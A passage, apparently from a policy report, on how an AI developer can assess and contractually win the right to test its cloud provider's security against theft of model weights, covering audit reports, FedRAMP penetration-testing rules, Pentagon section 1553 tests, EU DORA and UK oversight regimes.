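The Microsoft case points towards the lower rate. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner doesn't find anything missing. Microsoft found out that a group had its key only because the group used it against a customer that kept good records. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model on private machines and never touch the developer's systems again. Even a developer or provider that detected the theft might keep it confidential.

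A theft would be easier to spot if a company sold the stolen model, because researchers could compare its answers with the original's. The distillation campaigns are also weak evidence that the companies running them don't have the weights. By mid-2026, according to Help Net Security, the Chinese company Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A company that already had those models' weights would have had little reason to do this. But an intelligence agency might have the weights without sharing them with Z.AI.

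## Judging the evidence a provider offers

Customers can't rehearse an attack like Storm-0558's on Microsoft, so they have to judge the layers they may not test by what other people have found there. They can't tell from the ban on customer testing how thoroughly those people have looked.

Apart from outside bounty researchers, the people who examine these layers are the provider's own red team, security firms it hires to attack it, and auditors who check whether it follows its own procedures. The provider normally pays them all. An assessor may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh, but it may also lose its accreditation if it misses something obvious.

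If Larkfield asked AWS whether anyone at AWS, or an intruder posing as an employee, could read the memory of the GPU servers that hold Larkfield's weights, AWS would probably reply with a set of documents.

### Certificates and audit reports

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls, measured against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A control is a rule together with the means of enforcing it, such as removing an engineer's access within a day after they leave. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls looked adequate on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months.

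Auditors do much of their checking by sampling. An auditor might pick 25 people who left during the year and compare their leaving dates with the dates they lost access. Customers can normally read the whole report if they agree to keep it confidential. The most useful part is the list of tests, with the exceptions the auditor found.

Larkfield could learn from such a report that AWS restricts who may log in to its host machines, and that managers had approved the access requests the auditor sampled. It would learn much less about whether a skilled intruder could get around those restrictions. If the provider lists an annual penetration test among its controls, the auditor confirms that the test took place but doesn't repeat it.

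A SOC 2 report can also use the "carve-out" method, which excludes the controls of a named subcontractor, such as the landlord that guards the data centre. This matters most with newer cloud companies, which often rent their buildings. Larkfield would need a second report from the landlord to cover the doors and cameras.

An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for assessing its information security risks, choosing controls, and reviewing them. An accredited certifier awards it for three years and returns for shorter annual audits. Customers see the certificate and can ask for the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the company has adopted or left out, but they rarely see the audit report.

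These documents are good evidence about routine security practices, which matter because attackers do exploit carelessness in them. But the documents can still miss a serious lapse. Microsoft had both kinds in 2023, and auditors often check whether a company replaces its encryption keys on time, yet the hacking group Storm-0558 broke in that year with a signing key long past its planned retirement.

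### Reviews of a design

AWS's answer to Larkfield's question about memory rests mainly on Nitro, the custom hardware and slimmed-down hypervisor beneath its current virtual machines. AWS claims that its employees cannot log in to a Nitro host or read a customer's memory. It hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to examine that claim and published the results in 2023. NCC Group found no gap in the design that would undermine the claim. AWS has also written the promise into its service terms, so a customer could hold AWS to it in court.

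This evidence is public and unusually relevant, because it concerns the access that Larkfield is worried about. But NCC Group reviewed a design, and a programming mistake or a later change can make a system insecure even if its design is sound. Larkfield would still want to know who has tried to break into the finished system, and whether its own GPU servers run on the version that NCC Group reviewed.

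### The provider's own red team

A provider's employees can test more than any customer or bounty hunter, because they can start from a colleague's laptop, deceive other employees, and continue after the first break-in. Microsoft has described a red team that attacks its live cloud services without warning the staff who defend them, and measures how long they take to notice and recover. The team does not attack customers' data or applications. Google has described an exercise in which its red team gave employees a decorative lamp that attacked their computers when they plugged it in.

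These accounts show that the teams exist and use realistic methods. But a customer rarely learns which systems a team attacked last year, how often it succeeded, or what remains unrepaired. Without those details, the customer has only the provider's word, even if the team's work was excellent. AWS's statement that the Amazon Connect team tests its service rigorously is the same kind of evidence.

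An internal red team also reports to the company it tests, so managers can delay repairs or steer the team away from a fragile system without outsiders knowing. A provider that lets a large customer read a partly redacted red-team report offers much better evidence than one that only describes the team.

### What FedRAMP's testers have to attack

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. A provider seeking approval traditionally hires an accredited assessor to attack its service. The last detailed instructions, from FedRAMP (2022), make six routes of attack mandatory:

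| Route | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| Outside to the provider's staff | Phishes system administrators, and managers who may influence them |
| Outside to the cloud service | Attacks its public addresses, with firewalls and similar defences bypassed |
| Tenant to the provider's management systems | Starts with a customer's most powerful account and tries to reach systems meant only for the provider's staff |
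| Tenant to tenant | Uses one customer account to try to break into another |
| Mobile app to the service | Attacks through the provider's app, if it has one |
| Customer-side software to the service | Tests programs that the provider has customers install |

The list includes phishing the provider's staff and attacking one tenant from another. AWS forbids customers to do either. Microsoft bans phishing its staff but lets customers try to attack one tenant from another, provided they stop once the attack succeeds.

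The assessor carries out the tenant-to-tenant attack with two accounts in the live service. FedRAMP rejects tests on development copies because they are rarely identical to the live system, and it expects a live cloud to withstand the test. This weakens the providers' argument that attacks on shared systems are too dangerous for other customers, but doesn't defeat it, because an assessor works under a plan agreed with the provider and thousands of customers testing independently would not.

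The phishing exercise is gentler than a real attack. The provider lets the deceptive emails through its filters because the aim is to test people. The assessor records who opens the message, who follows the link and who types in a password, and victims then see a notice on the fake page that they have been fooled. The assessor must destroy any passwords afterwards. Another version tests whether an employee will run an untrusted script, which sends back only the user's name and the machine's name. A state hacker would use a stolen password to get further in, but the instructions for this route don't include that step.

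FedRAMP requires the assessor to describe how several weaknesses could combine into a serious attack. But Coalfire, a firm that assesses cloud providers, noted that the 2022 version of the instructions no longer requires assessors to include the route from the provider's corporate network into its management systems, though they may still add it. Microsoft's leading theory of the Storm-0558 key theft involves a similar path.

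Providers also have some influence over the test. They may ask to leave out an attack route that could seriously damage the live service. A government official must agree, and the assessor may record the omission as a high risk. FedRAMP encourages providers to report any proposed exercise that seems "too severe" for the service. The assessor runs the first test no more than six months before submitting its report and repeats it at least every 12 months.

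A service built on an approved cloud doesn't have to test that cloud again. If Larkfield sold its model to the government from approved AWS servers, its assessor would penetration-test Larkfield's service and normally rely on AWS's approval for the layers below. Larkfield's certificate would therefore add no evidence about the hypervisor.

Federal agencies can read the assessment documents for an approved service. A private company like Larkfield has no such right, so it has to ask the provider for the penetration test report or a summary.

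### What the 2026 rules change

FedRAMP rewrote its requirements in 2025 and 2026 and published the Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June 2026. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027. Providers with an existing approval under the older scheme, Rev5, have until their first independent assessment after that date to comply. FedRAMP will take no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, and it has opened a newer scheme, 20x, to all providers.

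FedRAMP's penetration-testing requirement is now much less specific. The previous wording, still available in Cloudaware's *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, required a test "at least annually" and referred to the 2022 instructions. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring* leaves both the frequency and the systems to test "organization-defined" and omits the reference. FedRAMP now treats penetration testing as part of finding vulnerabilities in general.

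A rule in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires providers to look for flaws "systematically, persistently, and promptly", using "appropriate techniques such as" scanning, bug bounties and penetration testing. The rule does not list attack routes. It applies from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

Elevate's *FedRAMP Penetration Testing* interprets this as ending the fixed list and making each provider responsible for choosing a sensible scope. Elevate sells advice on passing these assessments, so it benefits if the changes look important, but the new wording supports its view. FedRAMP plans to move retired guidance to an archive page but didn't mention the 2022 instructions in its June announcement, so their status is unclear. A provider could keep using the six routes or write its own plan, and a customer can't tell which from the certificate.

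FedRAMP still sets stricter requirements for Class D, the top class in its new system. Class D corresponds to the old High level, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures*. Under Rev5, FedRAMP (2026) requires Class D providers to cover penetration testing, an independent testing team and red-team exercises. A new applicant also needs an independent assessment less than three months old. AWS, Microsoft and Google have all won approval at the old High level for some of their services, so these requirements should still apply to part of each company's cloud.

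Under FedRAMP 20x, the provider chooses its security goals and how to measure them, and the assessor checks whether the claims are honest and the measurements work. FedRAMP tells assessors to look behind the provider's dashboard, because it can show green even when accounts are missing or nobody carried out a manual step. It prefers live demonstrations and data the provider can reproduce at any time over documents prepared once a year.

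Daily checks could produce better evidence about everyday faults. An annual audit may miss a server that a provider misconfigures in March and repairs in October, but a working daily check would catch it. It is less clear how hard anyone will attack the service. FedRAMP noted in its review of a 20x pilot that assessors were unsure how deep and broad their testing should be.

A developer worried about a foreign intelligence service probably loses more from the end of the fixed list than it gains from more routine checking. Under the old rules, someone had to at least try to cross between tenants and deceive the administrators, or explain why not, but now a customer has to ask whether anyone tried.

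Even federal agencies may find it harder to get extra details. In a May 2026 preview of the vulnerability rules, FedRAMP advised agencies not to ask providers for more information than the rules require unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. The aim is to spare providers from answering the same questions repeatedly, but the limit also makes the standard documents more important.

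### Officials who relied on the approval

The assessment documents help only if customers read them. The US Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General investigated whether the armed services did so in its *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements*, published in February 2023. The audit covered five cloud systems belonging to the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. The systems ran on three commercial cloud services, all with the necessary approvals from FedRAMP and the department.

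Each system had an authorising official, who decides whether it is safe enough to operate. The department required these officials to read the assessors' annual reports, the provider's list of unrepaired flaws and its monthly security reports. None of the five could show that they had reviewed everything required:

- The Army's official didn't know about the requirement, and thought the approval process had already dealt with the provider's risks.
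- The officials for the Navy's business system and the Air Force's Cloud One relied on scans of their own systems, which would not reveal flaws in the provider's.
- The official for another Air Force system claimed to have reviewed the approval documents at the start but had no evidence of it, and did not review the later reports.
- The Marine Corps official never asked for the documents.

The auditors read the documents themselves and found serious unrepaired flaws in all three cloud services. The number of flaws is blacked out in the published version. Some could have let an attacker bypass sign-in checks or gain extra privileges. The providers had missed the repair deadlines set by FedRAMP and the department.

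Some defence officials objected strongly. The chief information officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which approves cloud services for the department, argued that an old flaw isn't always dangerous, because a provider can reduce the risk without patching it. He also feared that the recommendations would force each service to reassess the provider, which would defeat the policy of "do once – reuse many". The Navy Department's chief information officer thought that, for some findings, the auditors might have misunderstood the rules or what officials had told them, but he agreed that the officials needed better access to the documents and should review them more thoroughly.

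DoD OIG replied that it wanted the officials to read the existing assessments, not repeat them. It accepted that some flaws can safely stay open for a long time, but found that the providers' records didn't show that they had reduced these ones to a low risk. Both replies seem right. Reusing an assessment saves money only if the new customer checks whether the remaining risks matter to its own system.

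The auditors didn't choose the five systems at random, so the results don't show how common the problem was, though the auditors suspected it was widespread. The audit also found that two of the five contracts lacked required clauses, including one obliging the provider to report cyber incidents. Officials added the clauses during the audit.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If Larkfield's security team files AWS's certificates and reports without reading the exceptions, it will know only that AWS passed. It may miss a weakness that Larkfield could work around, for example by moving its build system to a dedicated host.

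### How much a clean result should count

As with the lack of reported weight thefts, a clean result is worth more if a problem would probably have come to light. Suppose Larkfield thinks there is a 30% chance that a skilled attacker could reach its weights through AWS's layers. If an audit would reveal such a route only one time in 20, a clean audit should hardly change that estimate:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 0.289

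If a penetration test would find the route six times in ten, a clean result should halve the estimate to about 15%:

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70) ≈ 0.146

If an attack that would find the route nine times in ten fails to find it, the probability that the route exists should fall to about 4%. All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rates, but they show why even many certificates can provide little evidence about whether the route exists.

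The calculation is also correct only if Larkfield hears about every test. If AWS commissioned three such penetration tests and showed Larkfield only a clean one, the estimate should fall only to about 25%, because even if a route existed, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of the three tests missed it. So a customer should ask for the results of all tests from a given period.

The table grades evidence by how much it reveals about a skilled attacker's chances of reaching the weights through the provider. The order might differ for other purposes. For example, a SOC 2 report is better than a penetration test for checking whether former employees still have access.

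| Grade | Evidence | Who examines, and who pays | How deep it goes | What a customer can usually read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider's assertion, including a general account of its red team | Provider | Unknown | The assertion |
| 2 | ISO 27001 certificate | Accredited certifier; provider pays | Whether the company manages security in an organised way | Certificate; sometimes the list of controls |
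| 3 | SOC 2 Type 2 report | Accounting firm; provider pays | Samples of records over several months | Full report, in confidence |
| 4 | Independent design review | Security firm; provider pays | The design, but not necessarily the finished system | Whole review, if published |
| 5 | Internal red team's findings and repairs | Provider's employees; provider pays | Can be very deep, and can include staff and buildings | Seldom anything; a large customer may negotiate a summary |
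| 6 | Independent penetration test with set routes, as in FedRAMP's 2022 instructions | Accredited assessor; provider pays | Real attacks on the live service, within an agreed plan | Federal agencies: the assessment documents; others: what the provider agrees to share |
| 7 | Independent attack with full scope | Testers whom the provider does not choose; customer or government pays | Any route, including staff and buildings, and onward from the first break-in | Findings, on agreed terms |

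Grades 5 and 6 are close. A provider's own team may know the system better and spend months on one target, while an assessor may have only a few weeks but has less reason to hide what it finds. Short of grade 7, the best case is to have both and compare their findings. Grade 7 is rare, although the Pentagon has sought such tests for its own cloud systems.

A grade applies to one layer on one date. A provider might have grade 6 evidence for its ordinary virtual machines but at most grade 1 evidence for a GPU server it launched last month.

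### Questions to put to a provider

A provider may have good reasons to withhold details, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help an attacker. It can instead let the customer read a report without taking a copy, or have the assessor confirm specific facts in a signed letter. If it refuses both, the customer should treat the layer as grade 1.

- **Which of our regions, services and machine types does each report cover?** The answer should name any landlord or other supplier that the auditor left out.
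- **When did someone last try to get from a customer's virtual machine into the host, or into another customer's machine?** The customer should ask who tried, for how long, and whether they attacked the live service.
- **Did the test follow FedRAMP's six routes from 2022?** If it didn't, the provider should explain which ones it dropped and why.
- **After phishing your staff, did the testers use the access they gained?** A count of employees who clicked the link does not show what an intruder could have reached.
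- **Starting from control of one host or one engineer's laptop, how far did your red team get, and when did anyone notice?** Customers can't run this test themselves.
- **How many serious findings have missed their repair deadlines?** The provider should list any that affect the machines or keys the customer uses, with the temporary protections in place.
- **Who can read the memory of our machines or use our keys, and would we see a record of it?** The customer should ask the same about emergency access and support staff.
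- **Do any of your signing or master keys remain in use past their planned replacement date?** The provider should also explain how it would notice one.
- **How soon must you tell us if an intruder reaches a system that held our data?** The answer belongs in the contract, along with the records that the provider will keep and hand over.

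## Winning permission to attack the provider

If a provider's answers to these questions lack detail, a customer can ask to have its own testers attack the provider's systems. The standard rules forbid this, but a provider can allow it by contract. The US military won this right after years of asking, and EU law gives banks a version of it.

### The Pentagon's contracts

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether military systems work in realistic conditions, including under cyberattack. Its fiscal 2020 report covered a $4.4 billion contract for Microsoft Office 365 services, under which the Pentagon planned to store classified and unclassified data in commercial clouds. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon watchdog flags cyber issues in DEOS, JRSS*, DOT&E considered it "critical" to test both the cloud and "its hosting infrastructure" by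 imitating real attackers.

In its fiscal 2021 report, DOT&E said the cloud contracts did not let the Pentagon independently assess vendor-owned infrastructure, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *DOD's testing chief wants cloud contracts to allow for more security checks*. DOT&E recommended renegotiating them and writing the right to make such assessments into future contracts. Nickolas Guertin, who went on to lead the office, had called the restriction "a severe limitation" at his confirmation hearing. He told Congress that the only way to test whether a system can withstand a cyberattack is to carry one out in a test environment.

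The Pentagon was a far bigger customer than Larkfield, but it too depended on the providers' documents for the layers beneath its own accounts. The Inspector General's auditors later found that officials had not properly reviewed those documents.

### What section 1553 allows

Congress gave DOT&E most of what it wanted in section 1553 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023, which became law on 23 December 2022. The text appears as a note in the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program*. It gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 21 June 2023, to adopt a policy and plan for testing commercial clouds that hold classified data. Under that policy, new contracts for storing or processing such data must let the Secretary conduct "independent, threat-realistic assessments" of the provider's infrastructure. Congress named the parts that the tests may cover:

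- the storage and computing services;
- the control plane and the hypervisor, where they serve the Pentagon's missions;
- the supporting systems that the provider uses to carry out the contract, and the connections to them.

Congress also defined "threat-realistic". The tests must accurately imitate advanced states "such as Russia and China". They must include both penetration tests in which the provider cooperates and no-notice exercises in which Pentagon staff try to break into and take control of the provider's facilities, networks, systems and defences.

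This goes well beyond what the published rules of AWS, Microsoft and Google allow. A test without notice can show whether the provider's staff would spot an intruder, which is hard to learn when the customer has announced the test on a form. Testers who may take control of the provider's network can also find out what an intruder could reach after the first break-in. Congress did not mention deceiving the provider's employees. Imitating a Chinese or Russian agency would be hard without deception, so a contract should say whether it is allowed.

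The right covers only clouds for classified data, and mainly the parts that serve the Pentagon. If a developer's model ran in such a cloud, the Pentagon could attack the machines beneath that copy of the weights, but not the machines that serve the same model to the public. The policy may let the Pentagon's chief information officer and the director of DOT&E jointly waive any of the contract requirements. Congress required new contracts to permit tests but did not say how many the Pentagon must run.

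For existing contracts, the Secretary only had to explain how he intended to amend them. Alex Rossino, an analyst at the market research firm Deltek, told Nextgov/FCW in *NDAA’s cloud cyber-testing provision marks another hefty DOD compliance lift, analyst says* (2023) that the Pentagon would have to go back over dozens of contracts, "if not hundreds". It would also have to assign the testing to one of its own offices or hire an outside firm.

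### The plan to send in the NSA

In January 2023, less than a month after the act became law, the Pentagon announced a plan that did not depend on it. Randy Resnick, who ran the Pentagon's zero-trust office, said that red teams from the National Security Agency (NSA) would attack clouds run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, starting that spring. Zero trust is a security approach in which a system keeps checking every user and device, even those already inside the network.

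The four companies had just won places on the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a Pentagon contract worth up to $9 billion. Resnick's office had asked them whether their clouds could meet its zero-trust standard, which has a basic level of 91 protections and an advanced level that adds 61 more. All four said they could meet the basic level. Resnick wanted to check this and see whether the NSA's hackers "could get in and exploit data".

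Breaking Defense's *NSA red team will attack JWCC providers to test zero trust security* stressed that the Pentagon had asked the companies to accept the attacks and that the contract did not require them to. C4ISRNET described the exercise as one "of mutual agreement". The companies were open to attacks on their own side of the cloud, according to GovCIO Media's *Companies Awarded JWCC Contract are ‘Receptive’ to Red Teaming Their Side*. In the same article, McKeown, a Pentagon official, argued for treating the providers as part of the team. He admitted that when the Pentagon built and defended systems itself, it hadn't "done that great of a job either".

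The Pentagon does not appear to have published any results for the four providers. The closest public result is for Flank Speed, which Microsoft (2025) describes as the US Navy's implementation of Azure and Microsoft 365 for unclassified work. In spring 2024, after two months of preparation, a purple team of attackers and defenders working together openly tested it for a month. Microsoft and several military units took part. According to NIWC Atlantic, a Navy engineering centre that also took part, Flank Speed met all 91 basic protections and 60 of the 61 advanced ones.

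PEO Digital, the Navy office responsible for Flank Speed, says the testers combined penetration testing with demonstrations of the service, which is a good way to check a long list of protections. But this account concerns the Navy's own set-up, so it is weak evidence about the layers that Azure's customers share. Because the defenders took part, the testing also can't show whether they would have noticed a surprise attack.

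The 2023 plan is still encouraging for a developer that has no legal right to demand such tests. Four of the largest providers were apparently willing to let a skilled outside team attack them at an important customer's request.

### The first test under the law

DOT&E planned to run the first test under section 1553 in the last three months of 2023, according to *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)*, a chapter of its fiscal 2023 report. The test took place between April and June 2024, according to the next year's chapter. That was more than three years after the end of the fiscal year for which DOT&E first asked for such tests.

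The test targeted the cloud infrastructure of DoD365-Sec, a version of Microsoft's office software for the Pentagon's secret network. The Joint Interoperability Test Command, a military testing unit, followed a DOT&E-approved plan while DOT&E staff observed. DOT&E called the test the first operational cyber assessment of a secure commercial cloud under section 1553.

DOT&E issued its findings in a classified report in December 2024, so outsiders don't know whether the testers got in, whether they tried to reach the hypervisor, or how quickly anyone noticed them. It is publicly known only that the right in section 1553 has led to at least one attack on a provider's infrastructure. An AI developer can cite that as a precedent, but can't use it to judge Azure's security. The Pentagon's secret cloud may share software with the public one, but it would have its own machines and probably its own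 staff.

The testers were independent of Microsoft, but less so of the Pentagon's own IT managers. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides the DoD365 services, decides whether to pay for many of the test command's tests. In fiscal 2024 it declined to pay for several other tests. The managers of DoD365-Sec also dropped a broader assessment that year because they had decided not to test the service before putting it into use.

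DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) describes another test, this one of a related service. In August 2025, the test command attacked the part of DoD365 that runs at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon category for sensitive but unclassified data. The test fell outside Section 1553, which does not cover unclassified data. DOT&E was too short-staffed to observe the test but planned to review the results.

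DOT&E also dropped a recommendation from its fiscal 2024 chapter that the Pentagon conduct "comprehensive" testing of secure clouds under section 1553. A year later it repeated that chapter's other four recommendations but didn't explain why it had left this one out. It may have considered the request met or had more urgent priorities.

A shortage of skilled testers could explain some of the slow progress. DOT&E wrote that the Pentagon's cyber test teams need more expertise in cloud systems, and that it would study the effects of recent staff cuts. On the F-35 fighter, testers carried out only three of nine planned cyber tests in fiscal 2025, mainly because the team had lost people. A year earlier, in DOT&E's *Director’s Introduction*, acting director Raymond O'Toole listed testing in commercial clouds as a challenge. He also noted that the Pentagon competes for talent with companies such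 as Google and Amazon, two of the companies it would be testing.

### How EU law gets banks a test

Banks also rent from a handful of cloud providers. The EU addressed this in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. For the more important financial firms, a test works roughly as follows:

1. The firm's supervisor tells it that it must undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally at least once every three years. The testers imitate attackers who pose a genuine threat to the firm, and they attack its live systems.
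2. The firm lists the systems behind its critical work, including rented ones, and proposes a scope. The supervisor has to approve it.
3. If the scope includes a cloud provider, the firm must get the provider to take part. DORA helps here, because it requires contracts for critical services to oblige the supplier to cooperate fully in these tests.
4. The firm sends the supervisor a summary of the findings and a repair plan, and receives a document confirming that the test followed the rules.

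The EU's detailed rules, which took effect in July 2025, require at least 12 weeks of active attack. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the staff who defend the systems do not. If the attackers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password or a way past one barrier, so that they can still test the rest of the route. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together.

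DORA also lets several financial firms share one test of a common supplier if testing the supplier directly would probably harm its customers outside finance or endanger the confidentiality of their data. The supplier hires an outside tester, one of the firms directs the work, and the test counts for every firm that takes part.

A pooled test gives each bank less control than section 1553 gives the Pentagon, because the provider signs the tester's contract. But if a customer directs the test and a supervisor approves its scope, the provider can't quietly narrow it to its best-defended systems. On the seven-grade scale of evidence from the previous section, a well-run pooled test would fall between grades 6 and 7.

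The results go to the firms and their supervisors, so outsiders can't easily find out whether anyone has run a pooled test on AWS, Microsoft or Google. European authorities also supervise the largest suppliers directly and have designated 19 so far, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026).

### The UK's critical third parties

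The UK has given its financial regulators power over suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Parliament created this power in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025. The rules applied to no company until 13 July 2026, when the Treasury's first four designations came into force. These covered the companies through which AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle serve UK customers. On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

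Designated companies must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). The regulators can also demand information and make rules for particular suppliers. The four cloud companies publicly welcomed the regime. Google Cloud told Business News Wales that the regime could increase "understanding, transparency, and trust" if the authorities implement it well (*UK Financial System Strengthened With New Safeguards for Major Technology Providers*, 2026).

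In the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026), the regulators said they wanted to reduce the risk of disruption spreading through the financial system. A resilience test therefore mainly checks whether a service keeps running or recovers quickly. A thief who copies model weights through the hypervisor disrupts nothing, so a provider could pass the test and still be open to that attack. The regulators' powers also cover only the services that a supplier provides to finance. Their 2026 announcements describe these powers and duties but report no completed test of a provider.

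### What an AI developer has to bargain with

| Arrangement | What made it possible | Who attacks the provider | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA plan, 2023 | A valued customer asked, and the providers agreed | NSA red team | None published for the four providers |
| Section 1553 | A law about the customer's contracts | Pentagon testers | Classified |
| DORA | A law about banks' contracts, and supervisors to enforce it | Outside testers, sometimes shared by several banks | For firms and supervisors only |
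| UK regime | Regulators with powers over the supplier itself | Providers run their own resilience tests | None reported yet |

A few AI developers have enormous buying power. Anthropic has committed $110 billion to Amazon alone, about twelve times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract shared by four providers. But a developer has the most leverage before it signs, and much of Anthropic's spending is on contracts it can't cancel. Its best chance to get testing rights is when it negotiates an expansion. Heavy spending doesn't guarantee those rights. The Pentagon spent billions on cloud services and still lacked the right to test until Congress stepped in.

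A small developer like Larkfield has no such leverage. It might have a better chance of winning permission if it joined other customers who want the same test, or chose a smaller host that needs its business.

Neither Section 1553 nor DORA directly helps AI developers, because the first is for classified data and the second is for financial firms. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models and the physical infrastructure they run on, but it doesn't give developers a right to test their cloud provider. DORA may indirectly help a developer that sells to European banks. If a bank uses the developer's model for critical work, DORA obliges the developer to cooperate in the bank's tests, and the developer could reasonably tell its cloud provider that it needs matching rights to test.

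No supervisor does for AI developers what DORA's supervisors do for banks. The closest proposal comes from the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee. According to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), the committee thinks the government may eventually need to designate specific AI firms as critical third parties. Designation would put the developer under supervision but give it no powers over its cloud provider. Still, a regulator that asked an AI firm about its dependence on AWS might also want evidence about AWS.

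For now, then, most developers would have to get permission by contract.

### Clauses to ask for

The table adapts these arrangements for a developer that rents machines to hold its weights.

| Clause | What the parties should agree | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Named test environment | The sites, machine types, management systems and key service in scope | The provider offers a demonstration system that differs from the one holding the weights |
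| Dedicated hardware | Servers with no other customer on them for attacks on the hypervisor and firmware | A crash takes down strangers' machines |
| Starting points | Control of one host, and separately one engineer's laptop and account | The testers spend all their time looking for a first way in |
| Provider staff watching | A small control team that sees every step; the ordinary security staff are not told | Either nobody can stop an accident, or everyone expects the attack |
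| Stop conditions | Stop at any other customer's data or any sign of an outage, and a named person who can halt the test at any hour | Testers and provider argue about the limits in the middle of an attack |
| Choice of testers | A firm that both sides accept and that neither can dismiss for finding too much | The provider picks a gentle tester, or the customer picks one the provider can't trust |
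| Written authority | Signatures from the provider, and from any landlord or operator whose systems are in scope | The testers break computer misuse or trespass laws |
| Shared report | Every route tried, whether it succeeded, failed or was stopped, with repair dates and a repeat test | The customer learns only that the test "passed" |
| Timing | Before the weights arrive, then yearly and after major changes, with some dates kept from the security staff | A report describes machines that the provider has since replaced |

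The most valuable clause is probably the one that sets where testers start. A short test is unlikely to find a new hypervisor flaw, so the provider can give the testers control of one host and let them spend all their time on what an attacker could do from there.

Suppose Larkfield and AWS agreed to such a test. AWS sets aside two servers of the type Larkfield uses, in a live data centre, with no other customer on them. Larkfield loads its decoy into a virtual machine on the second server. AWS gives the testers control of the first server's hypervisor, as if they had escaped from a virtual machine. They have three weeks to reach the decoy through AWS's management systems. AWS also leaves marker files on systems the testers might reach along the way. Four people at AWS and two at Larkfield know the dates.

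If the testers copy the decoy on the sixth day and AWS's security staff raise the alarm on the ninth, Larkfield learns that there is a route from one compromised host to another and that the staff noticed it three days too late. It could not have learned either fact from a document.

The test also helps Larkfield estimate *q*, the chance that somebody steals the weights through the provider layers within a year. Larkfield can treat *q* as the chance that an attacker gets a foothold in AWS's layers, multiplied by the chance that a foothold then leads to the weights. If it puts the first at 10% and, after the failed test, the second at 80%, *q* is 8%. If AWS closes the route and a second team can't find another, Larkfield might cut the second figure to 20%, which lowers *q* to 2%. These figures are invented. Two tests can't establish a probability, but they give Larkfield some evidence about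 the second figure, while the first remains a guess.

### The provider's objections

The providers' main public objection to testing by customers is that it could harm others. Dedicated hardware removes most of that risk when the target is the hypervisor or firmware, and providers already use it. Microsoft has isolated hosts for invited researchers, and Google gave the Amsterdam team a physical machine to itself. The control plane is harder, because a replica would lack the mistakes that have accumulated in the live system, and testing the live system could affect every customer.

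On the live control plane, the parties can limit how far the testers go. When the testers reach a step that might disturb other customers, they describe what they would do, and the provider's staff judge whether it would work. If it would, the control team gives the testers a leg-up to the next system. This makes the test less realistic, and the provider's staff could misjudge the attack or favour their employer. The test report should mark every such step so that the customer knows which conclusions rest on the provider's judgement. DORA's tests run on live systems, so EU lawmakers evidently thought careful controls could make the risk acceptable.

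A provider could also object that it has to keep its defences secret, especially from a customer that competes with it. Google has good reason not to let Anthropic's employees study its hypervisor, and Anthropic could reasonably object to Google learning how it stores its weights.

An outside tester under contract to both sides solves much of this. The provider keeps the technical report, and the customer gets the results that affect it: which targets the testers reached, how long they took, when anyone noticed, and when the provider will finish repairs. One of the customer's engineers could read the full report on the provider's premises and confirm that the customer's summary is fair. The Pentagon classifies the whole report, which protects the defences better but leaves other customers with no evidence.

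The last objection is cost. If 30 large customers each tested the same provider every three years, its staff would have to support ten tests a year, many of them repeating the same attacks. If the customers formed pools of ten, they would need only one test a year in total. If a test cost $2 million, each customer in the pool would pay $200,000.

Pooled testing suits the layers that customers share, such as the control plane and the key service. It suits AI developers less well where their set-ups differ, for example if one rents whole buildings and another rents a few servers. Competing developers would also need someone neutral to direct the test, since DORA's approach of putting one customer in charge would let that customer see its rivals' weaknesses. A government agency or an independent evaluation organisation could direct it, if it could find enough people with the skills that DOT&E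 has been short of.

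## Depending less on layers that cannot be tested

A developer that can't get permission to attack its provider's layers can change its set-up so that fewer of those layers could expose the weights. The table lists these changes from smallest to largest, and a developer can combine several.

| Option | What it removes or guards against | What the developer still depends on | What becomes testable |
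|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated hosts | Other customers on the same machine | Provider's hypervisor, firmware, control plane, staff and building | Nothing new by right, but the provider has less reason to refuse |
| Bare-metal machines | Provider's hypervisor | Firmware, control plane, staff and building | All the software on the machine, including the developer's own hypervisor |
| Keys held outside the provider | Provider's key service | Every system that handles the weights once decrypted | The key hardware and its rules |
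| Confidential computing | Hypervisor and remote administrators | Chip makers, and anyone who can touch the machine | Whether altered software can get the key; the chips themselves, on a machine the developer buys |
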